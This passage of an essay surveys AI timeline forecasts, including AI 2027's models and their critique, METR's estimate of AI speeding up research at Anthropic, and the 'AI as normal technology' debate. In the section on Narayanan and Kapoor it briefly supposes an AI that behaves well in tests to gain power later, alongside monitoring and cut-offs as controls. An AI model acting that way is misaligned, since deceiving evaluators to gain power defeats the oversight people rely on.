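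The worst forecasts were about mathematics. A December 2024 survey asked over 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd himself had given a 7 percent chance that AI would solve one by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict it, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy."

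AI researchers haven't always predicted milestones too late. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* found that researchers in an older survey had placed six milestones too early and six too late, usually by a small margin. As a reference class, that survey would have reassured anyone deciding in 2024 how far to trust AI researchers' dates, but it would have given no hint of a 28-year error.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes computer scientists, economists, people in industry and AI researchers. Its first results pointed to much slower progress than company leaders were promising, as Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, by a later round, superforecasters had come to expect faster progress than the experts did. They expected AI to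 complete eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time by 2028, while the experts said 2030 and the public 2037. Even the superforecasters' date may be too late. Todd thought in October that AI was on track to reach six hours by the end of 2026, and eight hours is less than half a doubling beyond that.

The same round asked when AGI would arrive, assuming it ever does. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. AI progress had repeatedly beaten these forecasters' short-term predictions, yet they still thought AGI was two decades away. That's consistent if, like Erdil, they think benchmarks leave out most of what matters. But they may have made the mistake of not applying what they learned from their short-term errors to the AGI question. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

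### Scoring people and scoring methods

These results don't settle whether base rates work better than causal models, because the institute grouped people by credentials and Epoch AI grouped them by timelines, not by how they reasoned. A superforecaster may rely on a detailed theory of how models learn, and an AI researcher may just extend a trend. The Good Judgment Project did ask its trained forecasters to tick the principle behind each forecast. Epoch AI had 33 written explanations for the revenue forecast, but 22 were too vague to show even which kind of revenue the person meant. Some said only that they had extended previous trends, without saying which.

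The two formulas in the 2022 tournament are the cleanest test of a method here, and extending the trend beat typical individuals of both kinds. But a forecaster still has to choose which trend to extend, and Todd traces many of his errors to this choice. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the older pace, so he often put his forecast halfway between. The faster trend continued. Cotra faced the same choice when she forecast the length of software tasks, and her forecast was also too low.

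Todd says he also misjudged the shape of the curve. When a score is low and growing by a constant factor, a rise from 2 percent to 4 is as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20, but he had implicitly treated it like a rise from 10 to 12. He had corrected both errors by the end of 2025, and he says his forecasts improved. Both corrections made him better at extrapolating, and neither depended on a theory of how AI works. But his reason for expecting progress to continue was causal. He had argued in March 2025 that its four drivers would keep working through 2028.

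### Sentinel's new date

Some forecasters have now moved much further. In early 2026 Sentinel, a small team that watches for global catastrophes, asked its forecasters when there would be an AI "much better than the best human at every cognitive task," assuming no disaster or deliberate slowdown. In a reply to a reader, Sentinel gave the five forecasters' medians as 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050. It used the middle one, 2031, as its headline figure, after first printing 2039 by mistake. Averaging the five instead would have moved the date about five years later, to nearly 2036.

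In November 2026, Sentinel moved its date to about 2028 because AI was already speeding up research, which could become a runaway loop (Croxton 2026, *'I was seriously wrong'*, Defense One). If Sentinel still takes the middle of five forecasts, at least three of its forecasters must now expect about 2028 or earlier. Previously, none had given a date before 2030.

Yudkowsky argued from that loop in 2008, while Hanson thought the loop was very unlikely to let a single AI leap ahead of the world. Forecasters can now watch the early part of the process. Sentinel's reason combines a causal model with an observed change in speed, so it doesn't fit neatly on either side of their dispute.

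Sentinel's date is about two decades earlier than the panel's date for AGI, although its definition sets a higher bar. Sentinel's assumption that nobody slows AI down explains some of the gap, and the wording may explain some too. One reader told Sentinel that their median could be anywhere from a few years to a few centuries away, depending on how the question defined superintelligence. Sentinel replied that it didn't make much sense to worry about the definition for a regular newsletter. The AI Futures Project, which defines its milestones in more detail, moved its dates earlier in the same month, mainly because of an estimate that AI was speeding up research at one company.

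## AI 2027 and the forecasts revised after it

Besides publishing dates, members of the AI Futures Project write down how they think AI progress happens, simulate it on a computer, and let other people change the assumptions. No other group working on timelines has developed causal models as far. Kokotajlo founded the project after leaving OpenAI in 2024. He already had a forecasting record, because in 2021 he had written a forecast of the years up to 2026 in the form of a history.

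### A history written in advance

Two months after asking rationalists to stop saying "outside view," Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) on LessWrong. He wrote an account of 2022, then wrote one of 2023 that assumed the first was true, and continued this way to 2026. He had listed this method, "detailed imagining," under the inside view. He expected events to diverge from the story quickly, and he challenged anyone who criticized him for that to produce an equally detailed scenario from 2021 that had done better.

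| Year | What Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies turn language models into chatbots that are fun but erratic, and people pay for them | ChatGPT came out that November, and a paid version followed in three months |
| 2023 | The biggest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and the hype is "insane" | GPT-4 cost over $100 million, and the hype was intense |
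| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips, with export controls | The US had introduced strict controls in October 2022 |
| 2024 | The hype fades, and chatbots gain users more slowly | ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled |
| 2024 | Political campaigns use AI persuasion in the lead-up to "Harris' election" | Harris ran and lost |
| 2025 | AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts | Meta's Cicero reached the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022 |
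| 2025 | Companies compete to make models run longer before answering | OpenAI released o1, which works this way, in September 2024 |
| 2025 | Training a giant model takes a tenth of the computing it took in 2020 | About 1/240, if efficiency tripled every year as Epoch AI measured |
| 2026 | AI assistants do valuable paid work, but economic growth hasn't sped up | Right on both counts |
| 2026 | AI propaganda and censorship split the internet into four territories | This hasn't happened |

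A story this detailed is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it makes twenty independent claims, each with an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 1 percent. It makes more sense to judge the claims one at a time, and about half of them are close. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that a reader who missed the publication date could take the post for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years."

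Kokotajlo's mistakes about technology usually came from expecting progress to be slower than it was. He took his computing figures mainly from Cotra's report, and although he assumed somewhat faster progress than she did, he repeated her biggest mistake, underestimating how quickly algorithms would improve. When he was wrong about society, he expected more dramatic effects than occurred. One of the people behind his later scenario has acknowledged that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared," in a remark quoted on the blog Second Thoughts.

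It's hard to say how impressive the record is, because Kokotajlo gave no probabilities and nobody seems to have taken up his challenge. But someone in 2021 who assumed that AI would go on much as before would have failed to predict most of what happened in the first three years.

### The model behind AI 2027

The promised sequel appeared in April 2025 as *AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2025). It is a month-by-month story, written up by Scott Alexander, in which an American company automates coding early in 2027 and has a superintelligence by about the end of that year. It has two endings, and in one of them AI kills everyone. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks.

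The story came with research supplements, and the one on timelines, mainly by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, tried to justify the date. It forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder," an AI that can do an AI researcher's coding thirty times as fast and thirty times as cheaply as a person. The simpler of its two methods works like this:

1. **Measure.** A model's 80 percent time horizon is the length of METR software task, in human working time, that it completes 80 percent of the time. In early 2025 the best figure was 15 minutes.
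2. **Set a target.** Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of a month and a half of work. Lifland, who thought METR's tasks were easier than real work, said ten years.
3. **Extend the trend.** The horizon was doubling about every four and a half months. Each forecaster gave roughly 40 percent probability to a steady doubling time and 40 percent to one that shrinks by a tenth with every doubling.
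4. **Add a few months** for the AI to become cheap and fast enough.
5. **Speed everything up.** AI helps with AI research, so progress gets faster as the target gets closer. The model applies this only to the half of progress that comes from better algorithms, because AI help doesn't produce more chips. If AI triples the pace of algorithmic research, overall progress doubles.

Steps 1 and 2 need little theory, and a steady version of step 3 is ordinary trend extrapolation. The causal argument comes in where the trend bends, in the shrinking doubling time and in step 5. With a starting doubling time of T months, each doubling a tenth shorter than the last, n doublings take T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1 months. Leaving out steps 4 and 5, the two targets give these dates:

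| | Jurkovic's target (1.5 months) | Lifland's target (10 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings needed from 15 minutes | 10 | 16 |
| Steady doubling every 4.5 months | 45 months, early 2029 | 73 months, spring 2031 |
| Each doubling a tenth shorter | 29 months, autumn 2027 | 37 months, spring 2028 |

Lifland's target is about eighty times longer than Jurkovic's. This difference moves the date by more than two years if the doubling time stays constant, but by only eight months if each doubling takes less time than the last. The shape of the curve therefore matters more than the forecasters' opinions on what a superhuman coder must be able to do. Lifland's and Jurkovic's versions of the full model gave median dates of 2027 or 2028. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, put its own guesses into the same framework and got 2032.

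The rest of the scenario depends on what happens after the superhuman coder arrives. As a commenter on the blog Interconnects who thinks the scenario is aggressive but plausible puts the argument, people working without AI's help would then need a moderate number of years, maybe five, to build an AI that can do all AI research. Because they would have AI's help, they would get there much sooner.

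In 2008 Yudkowsky said that a causal model of self-improving AI could support only loose conclusions, such as that things should speed up, and not a claim about how much the doubling time would shrink. *AI 2027* claims that the doubling time shrinks by 10 percent with each doubling.

### A curve that reaches infinity

A computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the code and published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025). The physicist accepts that AI may improve quickly but criticizes the modeling, above all the curve with the shrinking doubling time.

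If each doubling takes a tenth less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period equal to the first doubling time divided by 0.1. For *AI 2027* that is 45 months, after which the formula gives nonsense. The date also hardly depends on the starting horizon. titotal notes that the curve would still reach a superhuman coder before the end of 2029 if it started at a horizon of one nanosecond and the target were a trillion years. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

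A curve can be useful over a short stretch even if it breaks down later, as titotal grants, so the question is what evidence favors this one. The supplement had offered four arguments:

- AI companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this points the other way, because it makes recent progress look faster than it was.
- The step from one-month tasks to two-month tasks should be easier than the step from one day to two. titotal doubted this, since there are far more worked examples of short tasks for an AI to learn from.
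- The horizon had grown faster since 2024. That could equally mean a new steady pace or a one-time boost.
- A truly superhuman AI should have an infinite horizon. The supplement itself wasn't sure of this, because AIs might always fail more often at longer tasks.

titotal also ran the model backward. It implied that AI research had already sped up a great deal between 2022 and 2025, while Jurkovic's own estimate was a gain of 3 to 30 percent. And one widely shared graph, which Alexander had called the scenario's prediction, didn't come from the model at all.

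The group's preferred method, "benchmarks and gaps," started with a different test, RE-Bench, which sets machine-learning research tasks. In the write-up, the group fitted a curve to the scores to estimate when AI would match the best human, but the simulation instead used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. Lifland said the fitted curve had "informed" those dates.

titotal's most useful exhibit is a set of six curves, each of which fits METR's data if you accept some argument for ignoring certain points. titotal doesn't endorse any of them.

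| Assumption | Reaches Jurkovic's target | Reaches Lifland's target |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling is a fifth shorter than the last | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s curve, with Jurkovic's typical values | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The faster pace since 2024 is the new normal | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Progress speeds up gently, as in the whole record | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
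| Progress stalls at ten-hour tasks | never | never |

Eleven data points are too few to choose among these curves on fit alone. This is the reference class problem again, because each curve depends on a judgment about which part of the past resembles the future. The causal model was supposed to help with that judgment, but here its causal part came mostly from the forecasters' intuitions.

### The reply

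Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal $500, agreed that the graph had been misleading, dropped the argument about release dates, and accepted that leaving out RE-Bench was plausible. They first wrote that the critique wouldn't move their median much, but Lifland later edited this to say it might.

They kept the superexponential curve. Lifland argued that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks, so the doubling time should shrink eventually even if it hasn't yet. Before counting any help from AI, he gave a superexponential trend a 45 percent chance. He thought that someone who gave it no chance but accepted the other assumptions should still put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 above 10 percent. He also said that nobody could check every part of such a model against data,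 but that leaving out important factors would be worse, and he called theirs the "least bad" model available.

titotal replied that, on the group's own numbers, the horizon would at some point go from 1,000 years of work to 10,000 in about five weeks, and asked what could cause that. The extra help from AI is in a different part of the model, and five weeks isn't long enough for the supply of chips, data or researchers to change much.

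Other readers disagreed about what the model was for. One complained that the technical details were free parameters tuned to fit the authors' intuitions, and that the forecast amounted to "these smart people feel this is about right." Another thought that was fine, believing the authors had started from general arguments and a detailed story, then used the model to check that the story didn't break wildly with existing trends.

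The model is easier to defend as a check on the forecasters' judgment. Lifland said that it had changed both his mind and Kokotajlo's, so it did more than illustrate what they already thought. But a reader of the graphs and simulations could reasonably have thought the dates came mostly from data, and Lifland agreed that he should perhaps have added a disclaimer.

The trend since then gives a partial answer. A 15-minute horizon in April 2025 would grow to about 2 hours by the end of 2026 if it doubled every seven months, METR's long-run rate. It would reach about 6 hours if it doubled every four and a half months, and about 16 if the doubling time kept shrinking, even before any speed-up from AI research. Todd, writing in October, expected about 6 hours. If he is right, the best forecast was the one that extended the recent pace unchanged. Jurkovic's typical curve, which put the horizon at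 250 hours by the middle of 2026, was far off.

### Later, then earlier

The forecast dates have changed several times, and so has the milestone. An "automated coder" is an AI that a leading company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers. A "superhuman AI researcher" is a higher bar, reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

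| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI for Kokotajlo, superhuman coder for Lifland | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | slightly earlier | slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

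On December 31, 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its old model with the AI Futures Model. The new model put the full automation of coding about three years later, mostly because the team now expected less help from AI before that point, which in effect weakened the fifth step. On January 27 the project published a clarification to correct what it considered common misunderstandings. The published scenario was a plausible fast case, so the later dates were not a retreat from a prediction of 2027, though they were easy to read that way. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when the project began, but he had moved it to 2028 before the scenario came out, and Lifland's was later still.

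Two weeks later, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, comparing its predictions with measurable quantities such as benchmark scores, revenue and computing power. They found that progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they raised to 75 percent in July. Most of the qualitative predictions were on track. If progress continued at 65 percent of the predicted pace, the takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

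A critic on Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the group's own estimate, AI's speed-up of software research had reached only 17 percent of the predicted level. Much of the 65 percent average came from benchmarks and data centers. The whole causal argument depends on the speed-up, so accurate predictions about data centers did little to support it. The reply was that revenue, which had been at 80 percent of the prediction, had since exceeded it.

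The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published on April 2, opened with a reminder that readers had been promised revisions in both directions. It moved Kokotajlo's median about a year and a half earlier and, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer*, moved Lifland's by a similar amount. Over the preceding quarter, the record length of task that METR found AI models could complete half the time had risen from about five hours to about twelve.

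By the summer the group had lost confidence in task length as a yardstick. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted on August 16 that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite one would do. titotal had made much the same complaint. They added two other yardsticks, AI company revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. They assumed that the part of uplift above 1 doubles at regular intervals. If uplift is u today, the target is U and the doubling time is D months, the wait is

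D × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo guessed an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20, which gives 21 months, or about May 2028. An Anthropic staff survey had reported an uplift of 4, and the group estimated from such surveys that the doubling time could be as short as three and a half months. Those figures give nine months. Starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly the lowest plausible uplift, gives 44 months. Uplift is closer than task length to what the forecasters care about, but it is much harder to measure.

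Kokotajlo found it striking that task length, uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same date. But he had guessed the parameters for all three, and the update acknowledges that its authors may have subconsciously favored their existing views. Less than three months later, they decided that the date was too late.

### November 2026

The reason was a report from METR on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded from it that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, the probability of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive. That is at least 4.6 bits of surprise, more than Christiano got from the Math Olympiad.

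They had been furthest behind *AI 2027* on this measure in February, but were now five months ahead. Part of that change came from progress in AI, and part from replacing their own estimate with METR's.

All the authors now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed things down. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. They tried several simple methods alongside the main model:

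| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in a straight line | July to September 2027 |
| Extend the automation levels Anthropic reports for its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point on a capability index | July to December 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Main model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

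The first row shows the case in which AI speeds research up no further than it already has. The straight line still reaches the milestone in 2027, because the starting pace is so much higher. A forecaster who distrusts causal models could therefore get nearly the same date by extending last year's trend rather than the one before it.

The last row shows how sensitive the main model is. The dates moved later when the authors also required a speed-up of about 1.2 in May 2026, because the speed-up must then have grown more slowly than in most of the runs that matched November alone. They looked for what had gone wrong with the model in August but reached no firm conclusion, so they replaced its forecast without knowing why it had failed. That is defensible when the news is urgent, but it makes the new dates depend heavily on METR's number.

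### How solid is METR's number?

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Their main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times its earlier level, the figure the AI Futures Project used.

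Someone who extended Anthropic's earlier trend in October 2025 would have expected a gain of about 15 points in a year, but the new rate is about 29 points a year. Yudkowsky warned about this kind of departure in 2008, when he argued that trends are unsafe to extrapolate once the thing producing them starts to change.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what doubling the pace would require. She did not work on METR's report herself. Her reasoning goes in steps:

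1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better algorithms. AI is speeding up only the algorithms, so for the total to double, they must be improving two to three times as fast.
2. Better algorithms take both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the speed-up in researchers' work has to be the square of that, or four to nine times.
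3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the figure now needs to be higher, maybe ten.

Anthropic's staff were informally reporting about twelve. If the uplift keeps growing with the models, she wrote, naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

The squaring makes the result very sensitive to the first number. If half of progress comes from algorithms, doubling the overall pace means that algorithms improve three times as fast and researchers work nine times as fast. But METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. By the same steps, algorithms then improve 1.8 times as fast and researchers work about three times as fast. Other ways of analyzing the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9.

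According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The redacted parts include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration, so outsiders have to defer to METR on that point. Such deference is one of the things Kokotajlo had complained about people calling "the outside view."

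A few days after the report, the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist offered a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The pace of improvement in OpenAI's scores had increased by about the same factor in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and the scores had then risen in a straight line. AI agents weren't good enough at the time to explain that speedup. Anthropic's trend hadn't sped up in 2024, so its speedup in late 2025 might be the same change, happening later. The leading score overall hadn't doubled its pace twice.

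This argument uses a reference class with only one member, though that member is very similar. It predicts that Anthropic will continue at its new speed, while the feedback account predicts that it will keep getting faster. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that its researchers were confident that extra training compute wasn't the explanation. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) offers a third reading that also fits the public points well, in which a one-time jump with Anthropic's Mythos model was followed by a slope about 1.6 times the old one.

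In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) stressed another of METR's findings, that it saw no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. This counts against a slowdown from a known cause but doesn't show that the acceleration will compound.

### Two more broken trends

The next surprise came from OpenAI, which published the pretraining loss for 13 models. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, before it is trained to reason or follow instructions, and loss measures its prediction error. OpenAI reported the loss as log-perplexity on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156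 a year afterward. Someone who extrapolated the trend in January would have expected a year of progress at the new rate to take about seven years.

The ordinary explanation is fairly strong here. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and fixed the problem in early 2026. On this account, its first big new model incorporated two years of accumulated research, and a few larger training runs followed. gw didn't claim to know this was true, but thought it was the hypothesis to beat and that METR should have discussed it. If gw is right, the flat line before February partly reflects OpenAI's stall, so using it as the baseline exaggerates the acceleration.

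Loss is also an unreliable guide to what finished models can do. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on the capability index. Most of that gain came from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good answers. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same point about Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published the company's loss curve.

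So far the capability indexes haven't broken from their trends the way OpenAI's loss has. METR suggested a reason on December 5, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which could hide an improvement in the underlying model. METR offered this as a hypothesis in a note that had gone through less review than its usual work. For now, extending the loss curve and extending the capability index would give quite different forecasts for the same company.

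The other break is in mathematics, where an AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Davidson's base rate for notable conjectures gave each one at most about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. For the six Millennium Prize problems still open at the start of 2026, that comes to at most a 3.5 percent chance that anyone would solve one that year, or at least 4.8 bits of surprise for a forecaster relying on the base rate. The rate comes from years when people did nearly all the work, so it may be a poor guide now that AI does some of it.

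It's less clear how much this tells us about AI research. A mathematical problem is stated precisely, and a computer can often check the proof. Most of METR's public evidence also comes from well-specified tasks. Deciding which experiment is worth a month of computing time is a different kind of work. It requires "research taste", the quantity that the AI Futures Project's main model now depends on most and has the least data for.

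## AI as a normal technology

METR's report was about how quickly an AI company improves its models. In April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027* came out, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that little can be inferred from this speed about how soon AI will change the world. They compare AI with electricity, computers and the internet, general-purpose technologies that most industries eventually use. Those took decades to transform the economy, and they expect AI to do the same. They count electricity as normal, so they don't use the word to mean minor.

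Narayanan and Kapoor make stronger use of a reference class than Hanson does with growth modes or taw does with failed prophecies, because historians have studied the past cases closely and the paper explains why AI should behave like them.

### Four stages, each with a speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a discovery to its effects into four stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model, and innovation turns it into products. Adoption is the decision by a person or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of that use, which may require firms to reorganize and governments to change laws. The argument then goes like this:

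1. AI helps or harms people mainly when somebody uses it, not when a laboratory develops it.
2. Every stage has a speed limit. Hospitals have to check that a tool is safe, firms have to change how they work, and much of what an organization knows is in its employees' heads, where no model can read it.
3. Most of these limits lie outside the AI system, so a better system doesn't remove them.
4. The economic effects will therefore arrive over decades, even if models improve very fast.

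Their evidence for the second step includes about 50 uses of software to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most of these still rely on simple statistical formulas that are decades old. A more ambitious tool, built by the company Epic to detect sepsis in hospital patients, did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already noticed. Self-driving cars are another example. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars also learn from practice, but developing them took over two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone.

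Narayanan and Kapoor also use the third step to argue that people can keep control of AI. They focus on power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and say that people decide how much of it to give a machine. They recommend audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs, and giving each system access only to what its task requires. In their view, a robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips faster would be sent back for repair long before anyone let it run a factory. An AI that behaves well in tests in order to gain power later is harder to catch this way, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and say developers can use other AI systems to detect it.

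### Forty years of rearranging factories

The main historical case comes from the economist Paul David. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors barely showed up in the productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from installing them until they redesigned the whole building around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers. They had to discover these arrangements by trial and error.

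Edison's station opened in 1882. Counting the same 40 years from ChatGPT's release in 2022 gives 2062, and counting from 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, gives 2052. Narayanan and Kapoor give no such date, and any date drawn from the comparison depends on which moment in AI you match to the station's opening.

"AI as Normal Technology" also cites a survey from August 2024, in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all work hours. The estimated gain in labor productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range imply that AI makes an hour of work about 25 percent more productive. If people got that gain in every hour they worked, productivity would rise by 25 percent in total. Spread over ten years, that adds about 2.3 percentage points a year, which would roughly double normal growth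 but is far below the 15 percent in one year that MacAskill needs to win his bet.

### Is electricity the right comparison?

Narayanan and Kapoor's reference class, general-purpose technologies, is a standard category in economics, and AI fits the definition, so they didn't choose it only because past examples took effect slowly. But economists recognize such technologies in hindsight, after industries have rebuilt themselves around them, which takes time, so a technology that changed the world without much rebuilding might never enter the class.

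"AI as Normal Technology" leaves out military AI because it involves secret capabilities and needs its own analysis. That is a reasonable limit for one essay, but military history contains some of the fastest adoption of technology on record. The United States used atomic bombs less than three years after physicists achieved the first controlled chain reaction. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nuclear power spread slowly, and that it is the better comparison for civilian accidents. Both technologies came from the same discovery, but they spread at different speeds because of who wanted them and how much.

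The technologies in the class also differ greatly from each other. Electricity needed wires and new buildings, the internet reached many homes over existing phone lines, and AI reaches people through devices they already own. They all required people to learn new habits and reorganize their work, and this common cause makes the comparison better than a list of events that merely ended alike. But in all the past cases people did the reorganizing, and none of the technologies could do it for them. A LessWrong post, *AI is not normal technology*, makes the related objection that AI's effects may well be gradual at first, but that this doesn't make AI continuous with past technologies.

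Narayanan and Kapoor have written that there is "no useful reference class" for AI risk, which is why they distrust probabilities of catastrophe. This is consistent with their comparison of AI to electricity if that comparison is only about adoption, since firms have adopted many technologies but no machine has ever tried to seize power. However, their confidence about safety depends partly on organizations adopting AI as cautiously as they adopted earlier tools, so they also rely on earlier technologies as a reference class when judging risk.

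In a guide published that September in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they say the core of their thesis is a causal account of how technology affects society, not a particular forecast. Rationalists would call this a gears-level model. Electricity is evidence for the model, and someone who rejects the comparison with AI still has to say which of the model's speed limits AI will escape.

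### The most aggressive adopters

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most careful users, such as hospitals buying official software, but that the boldest users will set the pace. While hospitals hesitated, doctors started using ChatGPT on their own. In one study, 76 percent of doctors had used it for clinical decisions. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year.

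Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their guide that such surveys count trivial uses. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but that figure included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent the year before. "Deployment is not diffusion," they wrote, meaning that a company can give hundreds of millions of people a tool overnight without changing how they work. For example, nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users used one on a given day.

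That last example can also count against them. When GPT-5 came out, ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically, and use of the reasoning models rose dramatically. A software update had removed that barrier. Other barriers will be harder to remove, and their example is American air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology.

The AI Futures Project's more important point is that its scenario depends on only three groups of users: AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation, know the tools better than anyone, and already use their newest models for their own research. Even if everyone else takes 40 years to adapt, AI could improve enormously in the meantime. The electricity comparison doesn't address this, because factories with electric motors didn't go on to improve electricity faster and faster.

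The two sides also disagree about how far AI can surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully beat trained teams of humans at forecasting events such as elections, because much of the remaining error is due to chance. The AI Futures Project replies that earlier estimates of the limit would have been too low. Someone writing in 1980 would have put it at professional pundits, and someone in 2010 at individual superforecasters, but teams and better tools later beat both. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that tools are part of what makes humans capable, so progress in AI improves human forecasters too. This makes their prediction hard to score unless someone specifies which tools the humans may use.

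The AI Futures Project draws its own historical lesson from Covid. On March 3, 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described a split between "growthers," who extended the curve of infections, and "base-raters," who thought that most of the world usually doesn't change very quickly. He cited Tetlock's research in favor of the base-raters, who turned out to be badly wrong. One pandemic doesn't show that growthers are usually right, and the AI Futures Project concedes that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing. It argues only that being very uncertain about a danger is no reason to act as if it were zero, and the example supports that point. The example also shows how much a forecast depends on the choice of reference class, since somebody who had started from earlier pandemics instead of ordinary months would have been worried.

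### Erdil's long timelines

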